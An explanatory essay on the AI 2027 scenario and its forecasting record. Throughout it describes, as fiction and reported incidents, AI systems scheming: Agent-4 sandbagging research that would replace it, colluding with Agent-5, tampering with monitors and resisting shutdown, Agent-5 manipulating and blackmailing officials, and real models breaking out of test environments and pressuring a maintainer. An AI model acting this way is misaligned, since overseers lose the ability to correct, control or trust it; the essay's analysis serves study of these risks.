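# AI 2027: how trusted AI agents take control in the scenario, and whether it is plausible

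## What AI 2027 is and how its forecast stands

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its own AI systems take control from humanity. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the others' material to make it readable.

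The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, first up to mid-2025, then the next stretch, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-plays in which people act out how events might unfold) and feedback from more than 100 people. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They first finished the race ending, in which OpenBrain keeps using an AI it has reason to suspect and humanity loses control. To show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, they then added the slowdown ending, in which the company shuts that AI down and humans stay in charge.

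AI 2027 describes its scenario as both the authors' best guess and "one of many possible futures". These descriptions are compatible, since any story with this many dates and figures will be wrong somewhere, even if its general direction is right. Much of the public argument has been about the year in the title. At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year for AI that matches people across the board. Their medians, the years by which they thought the odds were even, were somewhat later, as happens when a forecaster thinks something could come soon but might also take decades. The authors are also less confident in the later parts of the scenario. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027 they think events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than they wrote.

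Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. This can happen because developers don't write an AI's goals into it directly. OpenBrain trains its AI to follow the Spec, a document that describes how the AI should behave. Staff can watch what the AI does, but they cannot look inside the network to confirm that the training worked. An AI that gives honest answers may be lastingly committed to honesty, or it may have learned that honesty is rewarded on the kinds of question its trainers can check. The two behave alike until they face a situation the trainers did not test.

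In the race ending, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027. By August it has a superhuman AI researcher, which does all the cognitive work of AI research better than the best humans, and by December it has superintelligence. Nobody stops, in large part for fear of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. In 2029 a single AI, Consensus-1, replaces the American and Chinese systems, and in 2030 it takes over, after which humans cannot regain control.

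### The research progress multiplier

Most of that story fits into three years because OpenBrain uses its AI to do AI research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than without it. OpenBrain's multiplier in early 2026 is 1.5, so a week of research with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier reaches 2 with the later versions of Agent-1, the first of five generations of OpenBrain's AI in the main story, and 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027. It takes into account all the time research takes, including waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code fifty times faster than a person makes research far less than fifty times faster.

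At a multiplier of 10, a year of algorithmic progress takes a little over a month. Overall AI progress speeds up less. AI 2027 estimates that about half of it comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, which still has to wait for chips and data centres. If algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster and growth in computing power does not change, overall progress is about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as before.

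A high multiplier also can't last indefinitely. AI 2027 gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and AI then pushes the multiplier to 100. The cost would now halve every 3.65 days. It might halve five to ten times over a few weeks or months and then level off, because the AI would run into the same diminishing returns and physical limits that human researchers would have met years later. The multiplier therefore determines how soon a field reaches its limits, but not how capable AI would be at that point.

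The later steps of the scenario depend more on this speed than on the calendar year. If a company needs three months to test a new system properly, then at a multiplier of 10 its algorithms advance in that time as much as they otherwise would in two and a half years, and the tested system is already obsolete. From Agent-2 onwards, OpenBrain also updates its AI every day, so the version in use is never quite the one staff examined. Waiting would also put OpenBrain's lead at risk, since its competitors are only three to nine months behind. People therefore have to decide how far to rely on each system before they have had time to understand it. Starting the same sequence in 2032 would not help them, but spreading it over fifteen years would give them many chances to notice a problem and correct it.

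### How the forecast has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised that estimate to about 75%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

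Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. On another important measure, progress was either slightly faster or much slower than predicted, depending on which forecast is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks how long a coding task (in human working time) an AI can complete 80% of the time. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

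The shortfall that mattered most was in how much AI was speeding up software research, because that speedup drives the rest of the scenario. The authors had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought the speedup was at the scenario's start, putting it most of a year behind schedule.

Their forecasts nevertheless moved closer during 2026. The table gives median dates for full coding automation, the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The scenario reaches about the same point in March 2027.

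| Update | Progress relative to the scenario | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 65% | 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | no new grading | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, attributes the change mainly to faster growth in METR's task lengths and to the quality of new coding models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shows that the forecasts of two of the scenario's authors still differed by more than two years, although both were looking at the same data.

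The November update was a much bigger jump. It drew on several kinds of evidence, but the forecasters say a METR study moved them most. Between August and October, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3x to 3x. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and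 tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived from this a 1.7x speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 is about 1.7), which they estimate is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The speed-up surprised them, because less than three months earlier the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of one that large by November. The simpler extrapolations they tried afterwards gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so their 2027 forecast is a judgement based on several methods that do not quite agree.

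The 1.7x figure measures overall progress, including growth in computing power, while the scenario's multipliers of 3 or 10 measure progress in algorithms alone, so they are not directly comparable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the difference. Cotra is at METR but had no part in the study. If AI doubles overall progress while computing power grows as before, algorithms must be improving about two and a half to three times faster. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which Cotra puts at four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra calls the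 estimate very uncertain, and staff may well overstate how much their tools help, but it shows why doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other AI developers. The public evidence is less decisive. Lorica notes that the benchmarks show a speed-up of anywhere from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on the analysis, and that it falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers, which make up only part of research. Mowshowitz, who found the result unsurprising, grants that someone looking only at released models could see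 one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make this reading hard to sustain. Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely on this evidence, but a lead of exactly five months over the scenario's fictional timeline is much less certain. That lead also concerns only the speed-up due to AI. On the broader set of measures, reality was still behind the scenario when the authors last checked in August.

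Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report also found that AI is automating some components of the research, but that humans remain involved. This is the best evidence against a general speed-up across the industry, and it fits an old objection to the scenario, that automating one part of research mostly moves the bottleneck to the parts people still do. A month later, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI helping to build its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, and an executive explaining a quick run of releases has reason to credit the company's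 own technology, so the October report should count for more.

Anthropic may be further along than DeepMind, or the two may be measuring different things. The public evidence is not enough to tell which. This matters less to the scenario than it might seem, because the scenario requires only one company, OpenBrain, to be some months ahead of the rest and have AI that speeds up its own development.

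## How the AI wins trust inside the company

OpenBrain loses control of its AI in 2027 by handing over one job after another to systems whose goals its staff cannot check. The staff usually have a sensible reason for each handover, and there is no break-in or open revolt.

### What training rewards

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first succeeds in training Agent-3 to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Agent-3 then practises long, difficult tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This often rewards a little dishonesty, because an AI that covers up a failed experiment or picks statistics that flatter a weak result scores higher than one that admits the failure, unless the grader notices. Over many rounds, Agent-3's idea of honesty loosens until a lie seems acceptable if the task requires one. Training also gradually turns habits such as gathering resources and impressing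 people from ways of doing a job well into goals in themselves.

The safety team trains Agent-3 not to lie, and finds fewer cases of invented data and hidden failures as training goes on. But except on well-defined machine learning problems, where it knows the right answer, the team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. On politics or the risks of AI, Agent-3 tends to tell people what they want to hear. People also need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. AI 2027 calls Agent-3 misaligned but not hostile, because it tries to look good to OpenBrain but isn't plotting against it.

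Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets far more of the same training, mostly in huge simulated teams working on long projects. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 do the grading, so the graders are either weaker than the AI they assess or share its faults. Training leaves Agent-4 with a mix of drives, roughly to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It follows the Spec only as far as it must, as a profit-minded chief executive does with regulation. Individual copies don't mind when OpenBrain switches them off, as it regularly does, but the collective of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself. The collective knows that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to deceive the company to pursue them.

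Evidence from 2026 supports the account of Agent-3 fairly well. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. As Forbes Australia reported, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an extreme case in which it accidentally gave a model an impossible security test, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking (Fortune, 2026).

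These models went to great lengths to get a high score. It is much less clear whether more training of this kind would produce an AI with lasting aims of its own, as it does with Agent-4 in the scenario. AI 2027 calls its account of that change best-guess speculation.

### Handing over the work

By June 2027, about 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write and test OpenBrain's code, and the human researchers mostly try to keep up. If the researchers all left, research would continue at half its speed. Managers also start to ask Agent-3 how to allocate resources and handle the government. They are sceptical at first, but they can soon check its short-term advice, and they defer to it more because that advice is usually good. This record is only weak evidence that Agent-3 gives good advice on decisions whose effects are hard to judge, where an adviser that tells people what they want to hear does the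 most damage.

Agent-4 takes over much of the company's daily operation in September, including its cybersecurity. Some copies watch the network and look for weaknesses, which others repair. OpenBrain has good reason to give Agent-4 this job, since Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and China has already stolen Agent-2. But Agent-4 is also the AI that most needs watching, and it now guards the computers it runs on. Agent-3 still checks every line of code, though it is much less capable than Agent-4 and cannot follow its internal reasoning. Monitoring that reasoning also takes a lot of computing power. AI 2027 estimates that if OpenBrain spent 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, the monitor could cover about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

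By late 2026, real companies had handed only part of their work to AI and were far from being able to continue their research at half speed without their researchers. In October, for instance, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes.

### The memo and the vote

Agent-4 does most of its work well, because staff would notice and correct a drop in performance. It deliberately underperforms on research that would lead to its replacement, and on the small share of safety research that might expose it or solve the alignment problem. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's network improves its results on some safety tasks. Noise normally makes an AI perform worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately holding back and that the noise interfered with this. Probes of the network's internal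 activity also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

Researchers set out the evidence against Agent-4 in a memo. The safety team wants to shelve the model and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. But the probes are known for false alarms. The team has also tested its methods on AIs it built to be deceptive. Those tests show that OpenBrain would probably miss a deceptive AI, but they don't show that Agent-4 is deceptive. AI 2027 says it is very plausible that a real company would not catch such an AI.

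In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and officials, to decide how far to trust OpenBrain's AI. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The short summary of AI 2027 adds that the people making this decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

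The fixes make the warning signs disappear without changing Agent-4's goals. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disputes other parts of the story but finds this one convincing. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms predicts that there will be many warning signs, all ambiguous enough that people in power will learn to ignore them.

The fear of losing the race is realistic too. After the Hugging Face break-in, AI companies wanted the US government to step in because, experts told Fortune, no single company can credibly slow down without giving ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted rules that would bind all of them and a way to verify compliance. OpenBrain's committee has no such arrangement with China when it votes.

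### Why Agent-4 stays

Agent-4's main job after the vote is to design its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 wants it to serve Agent-4. Agent-4 therefore has to work out how to give an AI a chosen goal, which OpenBrain failed to do. It has 300,000 copies working at sixty times human speed, while about ten human alignment researchers have access to the project. It builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, without trying to settle what Agent-4 itself ultimately wants.

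Agent-4 does most of the work of making Agent-5 loyal to it openly, because the research is very similar to what is needed to make Agent-5 follow the Spec. When staff question something, Agent-4 pretends the matter is too complicated for humans and gives a confusing explanation. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to monitor Agent-5, Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system itself.

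Earlier takeover stories often had the AI escape from its datacentre. The authors think this is possible but not the most likely course, because Agent-4 would have more to lose than to gain. As long as it looks aligned, OpenBrain gives it more responsibility, the best hardware and the design of the next AI. An escape would put all of that at risk once somebody noticed. In a footnote to AI 2027 they also give three reasons why an AI might leave anyway:

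- It might find that it can't reliably control its successor's goals.
- A company in a race might respond to an escape too hastily to do much about the copies it still held.
- Copies outside the datacentre could act quickly, without human approval.

Harms expects Agent-4 to escape from OpenBrain. Harms argues that by then it will have read AI 2027 and will know that a committee could shut it down, so it would take control of its own machines, prepare for a shutdown and get copies of itself out as a precaution. If a scandal did end its use at OpenBrain, Harms thinks it could campaign to be recognized as a person, and several countries would gladly host it in return for help with their economies and international standing.

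The committee's vote favours Harms here, because two members changing sides would have reversed it. An AI that wants to survive has reason to copy itself out of the company in case such a close vote goes against it. Agent-4 also runs the security system that would have to detect a copy leaving. But a hidden copy with little computing power would soon fall behind Agent-5, so escaping would be a poor substitute for staying. Agent-4 might well do both, though if OpenBrain caught it copying itself out, the worried researchers would have the clear proof they lacked in October.

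### When the committee withdraws its trust

In the slowdown ending the committee votes 6–4 the other way, but it doesn't shut Agent-4 down at once. It locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies have been using to coordinate, so they have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had before. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its past research. The versions contradict one another. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret the inside of a neural network and had kept this secret so that it could use the method on its successor. OpenBrain's leaders accept this as proof and shut Agent-4 down.

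Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training that reasoning to look good. Its training is otherwise much the same, so Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can now read its plans. It multiplies the pace of AI research by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The researchers try one training method after another and read the AI's reasoning to see which goals each produced. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. OpenBrain loses its lead by going back to a weaker AI, and DeepCent has caught up by December 2027. But the President has had five rival companies sell their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, which lets it slowly pull ahead again in February 2028.

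Even in this ending, people soon trust AI beyond what they can verify. Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April 2028, only four months later than superintelligence in the race ending. AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety, and some of the alignment team beg for more time but don't get it. However, the team was right that Safer-2 was aligned, and Safer-4 turns out to be aligned too.

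The Oversight Committee now controls the most powerful AI in the world. The committee has five to ten technology executives and as many government officials, including the President. Its members let the 2028 election go ahead more or less fairly, but the authors don't think this arrangement can last. They think the committee must eventually either give up its power or use the AI to subvert democracy, and they consider both plausible.

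Harms thinks this ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Political leaders are used to managing people, so Harms expects them to ask for better oversight, not a fundamentally different kind of AI. A country that went back to a weaker model would be overtaken, and if both countries paused, some developers would take the models elsewhere and carry on. Harms also objects on technical grounds that developers who select strongly for AIs that seem safe may end up with AIs that are good at seeming safe.

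*AI 2027* acknowledges that its slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and presents it as a forecast, not a recommendation, though it considers voting to slow down better than voting to race. That ending gains four months and puts the most powerful AI in the hands of one committee. In contrast, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, with more transparency from the companies and power spread across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

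### Is the AI's reasoning still readable?

Much of the difference between the endings depends on whether people can read what the AI is thinking. Today's models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning and reading it back. Each word or word fragment carries little information, about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000) if the model chooses from 100,000 of them. In March 2027 OpenBrain gives Agent-3 a method called neuralese, which feeds thousands of numbers from inside the network straight back into it. This could carry over 1,000 times more information, but in a form people can't read. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that first automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

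In late 2026 leading models still put much of their reasoning into words, and researchers can learn a lot by reading it. But the models also do more reasoning without writing it down. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

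The institute also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the test measured ability rather than inclination. But a monitor that checks only actions now misses more than it used to, so it matters more that people can also read the models' reasoning. They still can, although the reasoning leaves out more than it used to.

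### What the 2026 incidents have in common with Agent-4

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

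Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It treated them mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer took those statements at face value. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

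These models behaved more like Agent-3, doing whatever seemed to get the task done, and were not patiently deceiving anyone. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide what the models had done. An AI like Agent-4, which is waiting to design its own successor, would be unlikely to risk exposure by attacking strangers during a test.

Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning would also have led one of Anthropic's newer monitors to wrongly classify the attack as simulated, which is a problem for anyone hoping to catch misalignment by reading an AI's written reasoning.

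In a separate case that July, Mythos 5 did deceive people, though not its developers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often attacked even in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Willingness to lie to strangers to finish a task is one of the habits Agent-4 needs, but it doesn't show that an AI has secret long-term aims.

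In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. However, these figures come from a simulation, and models increasingly suspect when they are in one. In its December study, UK AISI found that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In its own audit, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that such a suspicion had influenced a choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

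This finding is the closest to Agent-4, which passes its safety tests because it can tell them apart from real work. A model can notice a test without having anything to hide, and it may behave just as well when it thinks nobody is testing it. But the more often models suspect a test, the less their good behaviour in tests shows how they would act with real responsibility.

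## How its authority spreads to government and the economy

The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-5's predecessor, and nothing has gone visibly wrong by the time OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027. Agent-5's role then grows, with approval at almost every step from people who could refuse. By the end of 2028, it advises most of the people who run the United States, has a place in the armed forces and directs the construction of whole industrial zones.

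### An adviser to everyone

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 learns office politics from OpenBrain's emails and internal messages. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop the project and makes sure none appears. It also works out what would make the committee trust it more, and supplies that quickly and with great polish. Teams of copies build prototypes to show what Agent-5 could do with more autonomy, such as running power plants, inventing profitable products, lobbying officials for OpenBrain and carrying out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy in all these areas. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and the race continues.

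In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Separate copies on extra-secure machines handle classified material. Agent-5 appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. Within a few months, officials depend on it for their work and would miss it like a best friend. Agent-5 uses this position to slant its advice and broker favours, for example by mentioning that a certain senator might support an official's plans in return for help with something else. It mostly follows the rules, and would blackmail a stubborn official only if it were extremely sure it wouldn't be caught.

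Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup at this point, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to let them hand over more authority. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, which the authorities almost always give. OpenBrain also releases it to the public, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. This matters because Agent-5 could help somebody build a bioweapon, but the safety case doesn't cover what Agent-5 might do for its own purposes. An AI that wanted power for itself would also have good reason to refuse to help terrorists. Many people then lose their jobs, but copies of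 Agent-5 in government manage the change so well that those people don't mind.

### How much persuasion this takes

In AI 2027, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and corporate politics extremely well. The scenario allows that a superintelligence might be able to talk anybody into anything, but deliberately leaves that ability out of the story. It adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist.

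The claim is probably right about charm and rhetoric. The committee decided months ago that things were fine, so Agent-5 only has to keep its members from changing their minds. But a lobbyist usually represents one side, and officials can hear from the other. Agent-5 advises all sides and its copies share a memory, which is part of the reason Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants officials to consult AIs loyal to them. Agent-5 also gives better advice than anyone else, so officials who ignore it are worse off. And it has to predict what would alarm the committee and tamper with the monitoring system, all without ever getting caught. A typical lobbyist could not do that, so the claim seems wrong about strategy.

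The scenario also depends on China being close behind. If China were two years behind instead of three months, the committee could spend half a year testing Agent-5 and lose very little.

The scenario also depends on critics losing credibility. By December 2027, people remember warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes that never came true, and they dismiss the new warnings as more of the same. Something like this had already happened by 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who are among the scenario's best-known critics, noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened. Since then, however, AI models have broken into companies' systems, so people who warn about AI can now point to real incidents.

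The public mood also changes very quickly in the scenario. In October 2027, after the leaked memo, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem and Congress is issuing subpoenas. By the holidays, the country is full of optimism. A booming economy would improve the mood, but two months is a short time for people to forget so much.

### The military and the factories

In 2028 Agent-5 tells the US military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons within a few months that can resist all of this. Commanders would probably rely on Agent-5 to check these claims too. They are uncomfortable about letting AI act without a person approving each action, but they go ahead because of the threat. In Beijing, China's AI is making the same argument. By then the two AIs have agreed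 to support each other against the humans, and as each country arms, it makes the warnings given to the other come true.

To build the weapons faster, both countries set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI act as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move in for the high salaries, and Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of factory construction through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

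AI 2027 compares this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. It notes that a car factory today needs less than a year to produce roughly its own weight in cars, and suggests that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might reproduce itself about as fast. Today's economy takes about twenty years to double. In the scenario, growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 32-fold) over a few years, which would cut the doubling time to about seven and a half months.

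The car factory is a weak guide, because producing its own weight in cars is not the same as building another factory, which would also require steel, chips and machine tools. AI 2027 calls all of this hard to predict. Even in the slower version, Agent-5 would have a great deal of power, but it would depend for longer on people who could stop following its instructions.

### Would institutions move this fast?

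Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread much more slowly than it does in AI 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after the scenario, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Change is gradual because someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to decide to use it, and then organisations, laws and habits have to adapt. They expect this to take decades, and to go slowest where mistakes could do serious harm.

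One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. They also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

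They also see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They argue that people will always be tempted to let it do larger tasks from start to finish, but that the risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking the results. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, summarises it as a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep humans in the loop. AI 2027 disputes the prediction and expects people to take humans out of the loop.

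Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this would do little to stop Agent-5, because the officials who follow its advice believe, correctly in the short run, that they are serving their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors can open a chatbot without their hospital's approval, and one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. On the day AI 2027 appeared, several news outlets reported that AI had plausibly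 determined President Trump's tariff rates, because the formula matched what four popular models recommended. The government denies this but has not said who did the calculation. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than in the scenario.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can have access to AI without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used those models on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors can still lose their licence or be sued, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect them to hand their decisions to ChatGPT.

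They make the stronger case about doctors, but AI 2027 doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI quickly. The AI Futures Project points out that the adopters that matter most in the scenario are the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. Using AI as an adviser also faces fewer barriers than almost any other use, because an official can start asking it questions without changing a law or reorganizing an office.

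The AI Futures Project accepts that robots and factory conversions face more barriers, though it thinks AI can help overcome them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. The special economic zones in AI 2027 avoid such problems only because governments agree to waive the rules, so Agent-5 has to win over politicians before it can build much.

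### What armed forces have done so far

The objection is weakest for the military, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat as an exception. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, argues that the usual restraints work badly there because armed forces fear falling behind an enemy, much of the harm from their mistakes falls on other people, and secrecy makes those mistakes hard to discover. Under a programme called "Test in Ukraine", for instance, foreign companies try out weapons in combat without waiting months for permits, and Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk if the weapons fail.

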